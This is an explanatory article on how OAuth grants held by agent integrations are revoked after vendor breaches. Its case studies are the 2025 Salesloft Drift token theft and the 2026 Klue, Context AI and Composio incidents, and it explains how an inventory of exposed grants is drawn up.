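# Mass revocation of OAuth tokens and delegated grants held by compromised agent integrations

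## How an agent integration gets access, and who can take it away

Mass revocation means withdrawing, all at once or in quick succession, the standing permissions that many organisations have given to the same agent integration. An agent integration is a third-party program, often an AI agent or chatbot, that a customer has allowed to read or act in its accounts on other services. The company that makes and runs the integration is the vendor. The services that hold the customer's data, such as Salesforce, Google Workspace and Slack, are platforms, and each customer's separate account on a platform is a tenant. Intruders who break into a vendor can steal the permissions and use them from their own machines until someone withdraws them. Customers of three vendors, Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue, have had to deal with such thefts since August 2025.

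Most of these permissions rely on OAuth, the standard that lets an app use a platform on a customer's behalf without being given a password. Who can revoke an app's access depends largely on how OAuth grants it.

### One chatbot, two platforms

A sales chatbot on a company's website might talk to visitors, save what it learns in Salesforce, where the company keeps its customer records, and send follow-up mail from a salesperson's Gmail account. Salesloft's Drift is one such product. Krebs on Security (2025) describes it as the technology behind an AI chatbot on many corporate websites, and TechRadar's *Google warns Salesloft Drift attack may have compromised Workspace accounts* mentions the link that copies conversations, leads and support cases into Salesforce.

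OAuth gives each app its own credential, so a customer can withdraw one without affecting the others. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the text of the standard, lists the problems with connecting the bot by giving its vendor the passwords instead. The vendor has to store the password, typically in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs. The customer can cut off one vendor only by changing the password, which cuts off every other vendor that shares it.

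The vendor first registers its app with each platform. Google issues a client ID and, if the app runs on a server, a client secret. These identify the app when it requests access. Salesforce long called this registration a connected app, but since its Spring 2026 release it has steered developers to a successor, the external client app, according to Salesforce's *Connected Apps*. The registered app is the OAuth client. A vendor normally registers once per platform and uses that client for all its customers there.

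To begin the consent step, an administrator at the customer clicks "connect" in the chatbot's settings, and the browser goes to Salesforce's own login page. Salesforce checks the password and any second factor, then shows which permissions, called scopes, the chatbot requests. Scopes limit what the app can do. For example, a token that Google issues for Calendar does not open Contacts. If the administrator agrees, Salesforce records that this user has allowed this client these scopes, and this record is the delegated grant. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that the app trades for its first tokens.) Salesforce then sends a one-time code to the vendor's server, which exchanges it for tokens. The salesperson goes through the same steps with Google for the mailbox.

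The vendor's server sends the access token with every request to the platform. The token usually lasts a short time, about an hour at Google. When it expires, the server uses a second credential, the refresh token, to get a new access token without involving the customer. Refresh tokens can last much longer. Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, written for an earlier release, gives "valid until revoked" as the default. Microsoft sets a 90-day limit for server-side apps but issues a new refresh token at every use, so an active integration may never reach the limit. Salesforce has since tightened its rules for vendors. Its *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required them, by 11 May 2026, to accept single-use refresh tokens that expire after 30 days without use, though the idle limit does little against a thief who uses the token every day.

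Gainsight's *What Can I Do Today?* compares OAuth to a hotel keycard that opens one room for the length of the stay. The comparison fits the access token, but a refresh token lets whoever presents it obtain new access tokens. A draft from the IETF, the body that publishes the OAuth standard, explains that a refresh token creates no authorization of its own and only yields access tokens within an existing one. Cancelling a token is therefore separate from withdrawing the grant behind it.

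### User grants, administrator grants and pasted keys

The salesperson's consent to Gmail covers one mailbox. If forty salespeople connect their mailboxes, there are forty grants, and the company's administrators may have had no part in any of them. Salesforce's older default also let any user authorize an app after signing in. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) announced that from September 2025 most users could no longer authorize an app that nobody had installed in their tenant. Users who had already approved such an app could in most cases keep using it, so the change did not remove old grants.

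A single user's grant can still expose a great deal, because it reaches as far as that user's own permissions. Companies often create a dedicated account for an integration and give it wide access. "The Drift connection user" is one such account. Google's threat researchers told customers to search their Salesforce logs for its activity in the advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

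An administrator can also approve an app for many people at once. On Salesforce, the administrator chooses which groups of users may use the app, and those users do not have to authorize it themselves. Google offers service accounts, which belong to an app rather than a person, and an enterprise administrator can let one act for users across the whole domain. Employees then see no consent screen, and they may find nothing to remove in their personal lists of connected apps.

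An API key does not involve OAuth. The administrator generates a long string in one platform's settings and pastes it into the vendor's settings page. The key has no client ID or record of consent, and often no expiry date. The platform accepts the key from anyone who presents it and generally cannot tell which vendor the customer gave it to. Such keys are common among agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys and 21.9% for those that treat an agent as a separate identity with its own credentials.

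### Why a new password usually changes nothing

Changing a password after a suspected break-in normally has no effect on a delegated grant, because the platform checks the token that the vendor's server presents, not the user's password. Multi-factor login doesn't help either, because the user passed that check when giving consent, and the platform does not repeat it when the vendor's server requests another access token. Phishers exploit the same gap. The Hacker News, in an article contributed by the security vendor Reco, describes a service called EvilTokens whose targets typed a short code into Microsoft's real login page and completed their second factor, which gave the attackers a working refresh token.

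Platforms differ in whether a password reset revokes an app's tokens. At Auth0, which sells login systems to other software makers, a reset ends the user's sessions but leaves refresh tokens valid, according to Auth0's *Revoke Refresh Tokens When a User Successfully Resets Password*. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* states that a new password cancels access and refresh tokens for apps that read a user's mail, except programs built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool. When Google announced the rule in 2016, Winser and Chun also exempted apps installed through its Marketplace, but the current help page does not mention that exemption.

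Under Microsoft's rules, whether a password change revokes an app's refresh token depends on who makes the change and where. If the app runs on a vendor's server, the token survives when the user changes the password or an administrator resets it in the Azure portal, but not when an administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre. An administrator who uses the Azure portal could reasonably believe that the app has lost its access when it has not. Explicitly revoking the user's refresh tokens works in every case that Microsoft lists.

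### The vendor's token store

The chatbot has to work even when nobody at the customer is logged in, so the vendor must keep every refresh token and API key where its servers can reach them without human help. For example, a vendor with 700 customers that have each connected Salesforce, Gmail and Slack would hold at least 2,100 working credentials in one place.

An OAuth access token usually works on its own, while a refresh token that a platform issued to a server-side app normally works only with the client secret. A thief who copied only the token database might therefore lose access once the access tokens in it expired. But the vendor's servers need both the refresh tokens and the secret, so an intruder who controls those servers can probably find both.

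In August 2025, an intruder got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations, according to Salesloft's account as reported by CyberScoop. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and Hunters' *Salesloft Drift OAuth Token Compromise Impacting Salesforce and Integrated Systems* reports that Drift could connect to nearly 60 platforms. Google said that its own platform had not been compromised and that the theft did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's. The intruder did not need to breach either platform to use the stolen tokens. OAuth spares customers from giving a vendor passwords that it might leak, but the vendor still holds a store of tokens whose theft exposes all its customers at once.

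### What an AI agent adds

A platform treats an AI agent like any other OAuth client. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, starts from that point and then describes the problems agents create for this arrangement.

Google advises developers to request each OAuth scope only when it is needed, so that an app asks for calendar access when the user presses "Add to Calendar". When an agent chooses its own next step, no user action like this triggers the request. Its vendor therefore has good reason to ask in advance for everything the agent might use, which, as South notes, conflicts with the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. Agents also work unattended on tasks that can outlast an access token, so they depend on refresh tokens. A person who has to approve many requests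 from agents will start approving them by reflex.

Agents also reach platforms through intermediaries, often servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting a language model to outside tools. The agent proves its identity to an MCP server, which then logs in to Salesforce or GitHub with its own credential, often through custom code. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no settled way to track several in a row, so revoking the agent's first permission may leave another credential active further along the chain. Logs may not help much in finding that credential, because platforms often cannot tell an agent's activity from the user's own.

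Both papers survey standards and argue from them, but neither measures how revocation has worked in practice. The Drift theft didn't depend on any of these complications, since the thieves used stolen ordinary tokens to send ordinary queries, with no agent involved. The most tangible effect of agents so far is probably on how much access vendors' token stores hold, and how much of it nobody monitors.

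### Who can revoke what

Four parties can take access away. The table gives the usual position, and individual platforms depart from it.

| Party | Can see | Can revoke | Tenants within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The apps that this user has approved on one platform | The user's own grants and tokens | Part of one |
| Customer's administrator | Apps, users and often token activity in the company's own tenant | Any user's grants; the app's access to the tenant; API keys made there | One on each platform that the company uses |
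| Vendor | Every credential in its store, but not what a thief does with a copy | Tokens, where the platform accepts its request; its own client secrets; not, as a rule, a customer's API keys | All its customers' tenants, within those limits |
| Platform | Every grant to the OAuth client, and the requests made under it, on that platform | All the client's tokens; the client itself | All of its own, and none elsewhere |

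Administrators can see and control more than many of them realise. Salesforce shows them which apps are in use and by how many people, and blocking an app ends all its active sessions at once. Zendesk, a customer-support platform, lists each outside client's tokens and when each was last used. The vendor has a more limited view, despite its central position. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) explains that when Google refuses a refresh token, the vendor often cannot tell from the error whether Google, the user or the customer's administrator cut off its access.

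No single party can revoke all of an integration's access, and none has a complete list of what to revoke. The vendor is the only party that can act across both customers and platforms, but it is also the one with the intruder in its systems. Salesloft reported that it had replaced customers' and its own credentials, including OAuth tokens. But when a vendor deletes an API key from its store, the thief's copy still works until the customer cancels the key at the platform that issued it. A platform can revoke access for thousands of tenants in an afternoon, but only on that platform. When Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the product's connection to Workspace, any Slack token in the same store still worked. Larsen and colleagues therefore told customers to go through each connected application themselves and revoke what they found, which an administrator can do for only one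 company.

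## The 2025 Salesloft Drift theft and how access was cut off

Thieves copied data from customers of the Drift chatbot for about ten days in August 2025, and cutting off their access took longer. Salesloft, which had bought Drift the year before, revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August but did not take the chatbot offline until 5 September. Between those dates, Salesforce and Google each had to act on their own platforms.

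Much of the public record comes from the *Trust Center* of Salesloft (now Clari + Salesloft), where the company posts announcements for customers. The posts are undated, though some give a time of day. Salesforce's timestamped notices, Salesloft's status page and press reports from the time show when most of them appeared, to within a day or two.

### From GitHub to the token store

The intrusion began months before anyone used a stolen token. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm hired by Salesloft, traced suspicious activity back to 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept source code. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically).

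Salesloft's summary of Mandiant's findings also describes how the intruder used the company's personal access tokens, which let a program act as a GitHub user. The intruder used them to explore the account, list its secrets, and copy code and environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep passwords and keys for other systems. The intruder also looked around the Drift and Salesloft applications during the same months. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft application.

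The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft has not said how the intruder got from GitHub to AWS. The copied secrets are an obvious candidate, but Salesloft does not link them to the AWS access in either of its accounts of Mandiant's work. It also has not published the date the tokens were taken, so it is unknown when the exposure began. It had begun by 8 August, when the first known thefts from Salesforce took place.

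### What the thieves did with the tokens

Larsen and colleagues report that the thieves first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each Salesforce tenant. They then exported the records, taking names, email addresses and phone numbers from the user list and requesting as many as 10,000 support cases in one query. One of their programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". "Org" is Salesforce's word for a tenant, so the name suggests the program was built to work through many customers in turn. Eighteen of the twenty internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

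The thieves seem to have mainly wanted the support cases. Customers often paste passwords and keys into support tickets, and the thieves searched the stolen text for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Revoking Drift's access does not invalidate such credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own API tokens in the text stolen from its tenant. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

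The thieves deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so some victims could reconstruct the theft in detail. Cloudflare dated the first reconnaissance in its tenant to 9 August and the export of its data to 12–17 August. Okta, which sells login systems, saw a failed attempt to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce tenant.

The thieves reached email as well as Salesforce data. On 9 August they used tokens from Drift Email, the part of the product that connects to mailboxes, to read mail in what Google called a very small number of Workspace accounts. They could open only the accounts that users had connected to Drift, not others in the same company. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, investigated even though it had received no notice that the theft affected it. It found that its Salesforce tenant was untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one employee's mailbox.

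### How many victims, and who was responsible

Google told the news site CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations may have been attacked, according to The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident*. Soon afterwards, SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* omitted that qualification and said the attack had "affected" more than 700 Salesforce customers.

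Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), posted on 26 August, gives a much more modest description, mentioning possible unauthorized access to the data of "a small number" of customers. Both descriptions could be accurate if the thieves held tokens for hundreds of tenants but exported data from only some of them. Neither company has published a count that would settle this, so it is safer to treat 700 as the number of possible targets than as the number of companies known to have lost data. Those that confirmed losses included Cloudflare and the security firms Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint.

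It is also unclear who the attackers were. Google tracks them as UNC6395 and Cloudflare as GRUB1. ShinyHunters, an extortion group already linked to other thefts from Salesforce customers, claimed responsibility in a statement to the news site BleepingComputer. Google did not confirm the claim, and its officials told The Record that they lacked the evidence to tie the Drift campaign to a separate series of Salesforce attacks uncovered in June. According to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025), Google thinks the attackers were probably based in China. Larsen and colleagues do not mention China in their advisory, so that claim needs better support than Field Effect gives it.

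### The first revocation

In its first notice to customers, Salesloft wrote that it had detected a security issue in Drift that day and had already revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce. Field Effect dates Salesloft's confirmation of the breach to 19 August and the revocation to 20 August. Larsen and colleagues also date the revocation to 20 August, so the notice probably went out on 19 or 20 August. In its advisory, Salesforce credits its own security teams with spotting the unusual activity.

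The revocation covered every active access and refresh token that Drift held for Salesforce, whether or not the thieves had used it. It came two days after the last reported theft from a Salesforce tenant, when the thieves had already used stolen tokens for ten days. On the published dates, it prevented further use of the tokens but did not interrupt the thefts. Larsen and colleagues say that the thefts ran until "at least" 18 August, so there may have been later ones.

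Salesforce also removed Drift from AppExchange, its app marketplace. Existing customers could still reconnect, and Salesloft asked them to do so immediately. Salesloft told administrators in its first notice to open Drift's settings, disconnect Salesforce, click "Connect Account", log in and authorize the connection again. Each administrator who followed these steps gave Drift a new grant and new tokens.

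Victims learned of the theft some days after their Drift connections were cut. Salesforce and Salesloft cut Cloudflare's connection on 20 August and told the company on 23 August that someone had abused it.

Salesloft also assured customers in its first notice that the issue did not affect those who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. It repeated this more firmly in a longer post, saying it had "determined" that this was the case. That post almost certainly appeared on 26 August, seventeen days after the thieves had read Google mailboxes. Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* dates a Salesloft notification to 26 August, and Elastic gives the same date for the public disclosure.

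The company abandoned the claim in stages but never formally retracted it. Within about two days of the longer post, it advised customers who had used an API key to connect Drift to any outside application to revoke the key and reconnect with a new one. It said it would handle the OAuth connections itself. On 28 August Google announced the mailbox access and told Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft gave similar advice in a post from around 10 September, which survives in a dated copy alongside Salesloft's *Important Update Regarding Drift Security* (2025).

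### 28 August

At 04:09 UTC on 28 August, eight days after the first revocation, Salesforce stopped relying on that revocation and disabled the connection between Drift and Salesforce for every customer. Administrators who had followed Salesloft's instructions to reconnect lost access again, and the rest could no longer reconnect.

At 3:16 p.m. Eastern time that day, Salesforce posted that it had disabled all integrations with Salesloft's products, not only Drift. Fourteen minutes later, Salesloft posted an update that covered only Drift. It told customers that Salesforce had disconnected the chatbot from Slack, from the marketing tool Pardot, and from Salesforce itself. Salesforce owns Slack and Pardot, so it could close all three connections.

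At 3:59 p.m. Salesloft was still looking into "disconnects and sync errors" between its main product and Salesforce, according to the log in its *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). It did not tell customers until 6:15 p.m. that Salesforce had cut the connection on purpose. The timing suggests that Salesloft had little warning of the wider cut, although the staff running its status page may have heard later than those talking to Salesforce.

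The wider cutoff affected customers who had never used Drift, because Salesloft's main product, which sales teams use to plan and record contacts with buyers, could no longer exchange records with Salesforce. Salesloft called the cutoff a precaution and said that nobody had found malicious activity in the product. But Mandiant had not yet established that the product was uncompromised, and the intruder had been inside Salesloft's company-wide GitHub account.

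On the same day, Google identified the affected users, revoked the tokens granted to Drift Email, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and began notifying administrators. This was nineteen days after the mailbox access on 9 August. The 20 August revocation had applied only to Salesforce tokens, so as far as the published accounts show, the Drift Email tokens remained usable until then. Google has not reported any use of them after 9 August.

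### Client keys and the shutdown of Drift

Salesloft then replaced credentials of its own. On the evening of 4 September it reported that it had rotated all the client keys it managed centrally, presumably Drift's client secrets, and said this had invalidated every affected token. It did not say on which day it rotated the keys. The date of the report comes from Pingoru's *Drift Temporarily Offline Effective Friday, September 5, 2025 at 6 a.m. ET* (2025), a copy of an entry on Salesloft's status page.

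The rotation did not cover connections that customers had made with API keys. In late August Salesloft had advised customers to revoke those keys and reconnect with new ones, but on 4 September it asked them only to revoke the keys. Shortly afterwards it made the same request to the companies whose applications connected to Drift by API key.

Salesloft announced on 2 September that it would soon take Drift offline to review and strengthen the whole application. It shut Drift down at 6 a.m. Eastern time on 5 September, and the chatbot disappeared from customers' websites.

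| Date (2025, Eastern time) | Who acted | What stopped working | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Drift's existing access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | All customers who had connected the two; they could reconnect |
| 28 August, 12:09 a.m. | Salesforce | Drift's connection to Salesforce | All Salesforce tenants; no reconnection |
| 28 August, announced 3:30 p.m. | Salesforce | Drift's connections to Slack and Pardot | All customers of either product who used Drift |
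| 28 August, announced 3:16 p.m. | Salesforce | Every other Salesloft connection to Salesforce | All Salesloft customers who used Salesforce, with or without Drift |
| 28 August | Google | Drift Email's tokens and Drift's connection to Workspace | Google Workspace only |
| By 4 September | Salesloft | Tokens that depended on its centrally managed client keys | Drift's OAuth connections, by Salesloft's account; no API keys |
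| 5 September, 6 a.m. | Salesloft | Drift itself | All Drift customers; API keys that customers had not revoked stayed valid |

### The request to reconnect

According to Mandiant's final findings, the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Salesloft took Drift offline on that last day, more than two weeks after it first asked administrators to reconnect. If these dates are right, the intrusion was still under way when Salesloft made that request, when it repeated it on 26 August, and when it advised customers to give Drift new API keys. A customer who reconnected Salesforce on 20 August would have had new tokens in Drift's systems for about a week, until Salesforce disabled the app.

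This does not establish that the intruder took any of the new tokens. Salesloft lists several kinds of suspicious activity for the whole period, including copying secrets and code, but does not date each one. The intruder may have been active in Drift's systems until the last day, or 5 September may only be the date when the shutdown removed any remaining chance of access. Nobody has reported a theft from Salesforce after 18 August, and Salesloft wrote on 26 August that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity. That statement deserves limited weight because Salesloft also ruled out, in the same post, any effect on customers who did not use the Salesforce connection.

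The request was premature in any case, because nobody yet knew how the intruder had got in. Salesloft gives two dates for hiring Mandiant to investigate, 28 August in its update of 6 September and 26 August in its final summary, and doesn't explain the difference. The later date may be when they signed a formal agreement, since Salesloft had already mentioned hiring an unnamed forensics firm on 26 August. Even that was six days after the revocation, and for at least that long, administrators who followed Salesloft's instructions were putting new tokens into a store that no outside investigator had examined.

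The new API keys may have created a longer-lasting problem than the reissued Salesforce tokens. On 28 August, Salesforce blocked the tokens it had reissued to Drift, without anyone else having to act. But a customer who created a new key for another application in late August and pasted it into Drift, as Salesloft advised, had to revoke that key too.

### What came back, and when

Salesloft's main product returned first. On Saturday 6 September, the company published Mandiant's finding that the incident had been contained and that the Salesloft and Drift environments were technically separate. Salesforce re-enabled Salesloft's integrations the next day, citing security measures that Mandiant had independently validated. Records had changed on both sides during the ten days the connection was down, so Salesloft's staff had to reconcile the data with each customer before turning synchronization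 back on.

Salesforce re-enabled its Salesloft integrations but kept every Drift app disabled "until further notice", an exception Martin included in the headline *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Cybersecurity Dive had to correct its headline and story to make clear that the restoration did not include Drift.

Drift came back online on 16 September, after eleven days, with its core chat and reporting functions restored. Salesloft said that many of the connections to other companies' products were already working and that it would restore the rest as a priority, but did not specify whether Salesforce was among them. Mandiant finished its work on 30 September, having found no continuing compromise of Drift. Salesloft marked the Salesforce interruption as resolved on its status page on 29 October, and the Drift shutdown on 14 November.

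It is unclear whether Drift ever regained its connection to Salesforce. Salesforce closed its advisory on 17 June 2026 with the status "Resolved", but added no message about re-enabling the app. No public announcement of a restored connection has turned up from either company. Customers may have been told in other ways, since Salesforce had referred them to a separate help article for further details and Salesloft had promised to update its customers as integrations returned.

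By then Clari + Salesloft had announced a "gradual sunset" of Drift and said it would refer customers to 1mind, a company that makes AI sales agents. The announcement came on 6 March, according to 1mind (2026). Clari + Salesloft presented the change as a move to more advanced technology and did not mention the theft. Drift remained in service for at least part of that spring, since Clari + Salesloft was still adding subcontractors for it in late May. The latest public statement on Drift's connection to Salesforce appears to be from 7 September 2025, when Salesforce said that Drift would stay disabled.

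## Working out which grants are exposed

After Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August 2025, the tokens for Google mailboxes apparently kept working for another eight days. A company can only revoke grants it knows about, so it starts by listing what the intruder could have taken. The 2026 breaches at Klue, Context AI and Composio show how companies draw up that list under pressure, and at Context AI and Composio the first version missed some items.

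### What belongs on the list

The vendor normally starts, because it holds the token store. A full inventory has four parts:

1. Every platform the integration can connect to, including those where nobody has noticed a theft.
2. Every kind of credential held for each platform: access tokens, refresh tokens, client secrets, and API keys that customers pasted in. Keys that the vendor issues to its own customers belong here too, since a thief may be able to use them to act through the vendor's service.
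3. Every tenant, and every user in it who gave consent. Former customers, people on free trials and employees who signed up without telling their company may all have grants that still work.
4. Every copy. Credentials also end up in caches, backups, staging systems (rehearsal versions of a service) and the test accounts of the vendor's staff. Customers may have connected the integration to a sandbox as well, which is a test copy of a tenant and has its own grants.

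A platform can check the vendor's inventory against its own records of grants to the integration's client ID, and a customer can do the same within its tenants. Neither check finds API keys, because they have no client ID.

### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells market intelligence, and its Battlecards app exchanges information about competitors with customers' sales systems. On 11 June 2026 an intruder used a stolen GitHub access token to add code to Klue's integration service. The code collected customers' OAuth access and refresh tokens, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which reports the findings of the security firm Klue hired. CrowdStrike could not determine how the intruder got the GitHub token.

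Huntress (2026), a security company that used Klue, traces the break-in to a credential that Klue created for a prototype integration, which it later abandoned but never switched off. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that Klue's first public statement also blamed a "legacy credential". This is probably the same GitHub token, although Klue has not said so.

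Klue has not explained how the added code worked either. The code could have read the whole token store at once or copied each token as the service used it, and the list of stolen tokens depends on which it did. Klue disabled its connections to nine services: Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Gong, Chorus, Clari, Google Drive and Slack. Customers have confirmed thefts from only two, Salesforce and Gong (which records and analyses sales calls). Klue said in a statement quoted by Nudge Security (2026) that the stolen tokens were for platforms "including" those two, which does not rule out the other seven.

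The thieves worked fast once they started on a tenant, but they did not start on every tenant at the same time. McCabe and Feminella (2026), in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, counted almost a thousand queries in 15 minutes in one Salesforce tenant. Obsidian Security's *Technical Analysis of the Klue Attack* (2026) compares four victims. The first lost about 13.9 million records in an export that began immediately after the thieves had listed the tenant's contents. They probed two more tenants about three and a half hours later and the fourth after about eleven hours. Anyone checking the logs three hours into the attack would have found only the first of these four victims.

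Salesforce warned Klue of suspicious activity on 12 June. Klue says it disabled the affected servers and the GitHub tokens that morning, and also "rotated OAuth credentials". Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) gives a slower sequence, in which Klue removed its Salesforce access on 12 June and revoked all customers' credentials on 13 June. Both accounts could be right if Klue dealt with Salesforce first and the other platforms a day later, but neither account says so.

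Klue alerted its customers on 13 June but did not tell them which were affected. On 16 June, some Huntress staff received an extortion email. On 17 June, Salesforce disabled the Battlecards connection for every customer.

No published account reports that anyone used a stolen token between Klue's revocation and Salesforce's action. Datadog Security Labs saw the first activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June and advises customers to search the logs for 11 and 12 June. Obsidian Security describes thefts spread over a little more than 24 hours, which would also mean they ended on 12 June. OneTrust (2026), another victim, discovered unauthorized activity on 17 June, but the theft may well have happened earlier.

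So the thefts probably stopped on 12 June. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each of these firms could examine only some of the affected tenants. CrowdStrike found no sign of the intruder after 12 June, but it was examining Klue's systems, and a thief with a working token can query Salesforce without touching them. Salesforce's notice does not say when the activity took place or whether any stolen token still worked on 17 June. Less is known about Gong, whose *Klue Security Incident* (2026), published on 19 June, says that the company revoked all of Klue's tokens after learning of the breach, but not when.

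### Which logs settle the question

The platform's record of requests is the best evidence of whether a thief used a grant. A good record shows which OAuth client made each request, under which user's account, from which IP address and for what data. Huntress, for example, obtained query logs from Salesforce and Gong and found that the thieves had taken customer and partner data from Salesforce but had seen only details of Huntress employees in Gong.

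Salesforce keeps several such logs, and customers do not all have access to the same ones. Datadog Security Labs describes three that record API requests:

| Salesforce log | Identifies the app | Caller's address | Calling program | What it shows of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApiTotalUsage | Yes | Yes | No | The part of the API called |
| RestApi | Yes | Yes | Yes | The address called, and whether the caller was fetching a further batch of results |
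| ApiEvent | Yes | Yes | Yes | The type of operation, including further batches |

Requests for further batches are a useful sign of theft. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so exporting 13.9 million records takes nearly 7,000 requests, far more than an integration's routine work usually needs. Failed requests are also useful, since some of the thieves' queries failed because they requested too much data at once or tried to read tables that Klue's account had no permission to read.

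A stolen token makes the thief look like the integration. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) notes that activity in the earlier Drift and Gainsight campaigns often looked the same as legitimate traffic and set off none of the usual sign-in warnings. The malicious traffic was easier to distinguish in the Klue attack. Klue's app normally connected from Google's cloud, used one programming library and called version 64 of Salesforce's API, according to Obsidian Security. The thieves connected from elsewhere, used a different library and called version 59. A more careful thief could have copied the library and the version, but probably not the IP address.

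Searching by address alone is risky. Klue gave its customers a "non-exhaustive" list of four addresses. Gong used those four to work out which customers were affected, so it could have missed a thief who used a fifth. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, lists six addresses linked to the attacks, with no description of what the extra two did.

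Some platforms don't give customers direct access to request logs. Huntress advises asking for them and warns that a reply may take hours. Recorded Future, another Klue customer, had to ask Salesforce for additional logs, according to CRN.

The vendor's logs may show that an intruder read the token store, but not what the intruder then did with the tokens. They may also have gaps, and an intruder who can change the vendor's code may be able to change its logs too. After the breach, Klue expanded its audit logging for GitHub and Google Cloud and brought together logs it had kept in separate places, so its investigators probably had less logging data to work with.

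### Context AI and Vercel

Context AI's first investigation missed the stolen tokens. In June 2025 the company launched an AI office suite for consumers, whose agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026 it found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) says the company hired CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down.

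A month later, on 19 April, Context AI concluded from information Vercel provided that the intruder had probably also taken some of its users' OAuth tokens. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, was not a Context AI customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The intruder appears to have used that employee's token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Shutting down the servers in March had not cancelled the token.

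Vercel (2026) then had to work out which of its customers were affected, because the intruder had gone from the employee's Google account to their Vercel account, and from there to the environment variables in which customers store keys and passwords. Vercel first identified a limited subset of customers whose variables the intruder had obtained. It then searched more widely, checking requests to its network and its logs of variable reads, and found a small number of further victims. The search also found a few accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the breach.

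Vercel's own logs were the right ones to search here, because the intruder read the variables on Vercel's systems. Vercel still advised customers to replace every secret they had not marked as sensitive, whether or not a log showed that someone had read it.

Vercel also published the client ID of the Context AI app, which may have had hundreds of users across many organisations, so that any Workspace administrator could look for the app. Context AI's list of business customers would not have identified Vercel as exposed.

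### Composio, May 2026

Companies that build AI agents use Composio, a broker, to connect those agents to other applications, and Composio stores the resulting tokens and API keys. On 21 May 2026 an intruder got into an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems for failed connections. From there the intruder reached the automated repair systems and was eventually able to run code in the environment where Composio executes agents' actions.

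Composio (2026) counted leaked connections by application and found 5,001 for GitHub and 41 for all the others combined. Of those 41, 19 belonged to Composio's own test accounts. The test accounts were also a risk. One leaked internal GitHub token gave access to the company's production code. The intruder also used Composio employees' Gmail tokens to get into other internal systems that allowed login through an emailed link.

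Composio does not explain how it identified these 5,042 connections. It is clearer about how it chose a second list of 5,241 API keys, which its customers used to call its service. Those keys had been in a cache that the intruder could probably access, and Composio revoked all of them without waiting for signs of misuse.

The list of credentials that Composio treated as exposed kept growing. On 21 May, Composio said that a small percentage of users had had GitHub tokens stolen and that a few others were affected through API keys. By the afternoon of 23 May, it was advising all customers to have their users revoke every connected account, and that night it began deleting every API key created before 11 p.m. Pacific time on 22 May. According to *Composio Tool Deprecation*, by Composio customer Hatz AI, Composio's first message indicated that Hatz was unaffected. After the broader advice came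 late on 23 May, Hatz disabled its Composio integrations and revoked the keys for every connected account where it could.

### The whole store, or only the tokens seen in use

Composio's figures are also the best argument for a short list. If 5,042 connections were 0.3% of the active total, Composio held roughly 1.7 million. Revoking all of them would cut off more than 300 connections for each one on the list of leaked connections, and someone would have to reconnect every one still needed. A short list also helps customers, because a company that hears only that its tokens might have leaked does not know whether it has to tell its own clients about a theft.

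The vendor has reason to treat every token in the store as stolen, because copying a token leaves no trace on the platform. A token that nobody has misused may be safe, or the thief may not have used it yet. The fourth tenant in Obsidian Security's comparison would have looked untouched for eleven hours, and Context AI didn't know for a month that its users' tokens had been stolen. Revoking a safe token also does less harm than leaving a stolen one active, since the customer only has to restore a connection rather than risk losing its data.

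For revocation, the second argument is stronger. The list should include everything the intruder could have reached, and the vendor should exclude part of the store only if it can show that the intruder had no way to read it. Separate encryption keys or a complete log of reads might be enough to show this, but the fact that investigators have found no misuse is not. Composio's treatment of the cached keys is a reasonable model because it was based on where the keys were stored, not on what anyone had done with them.

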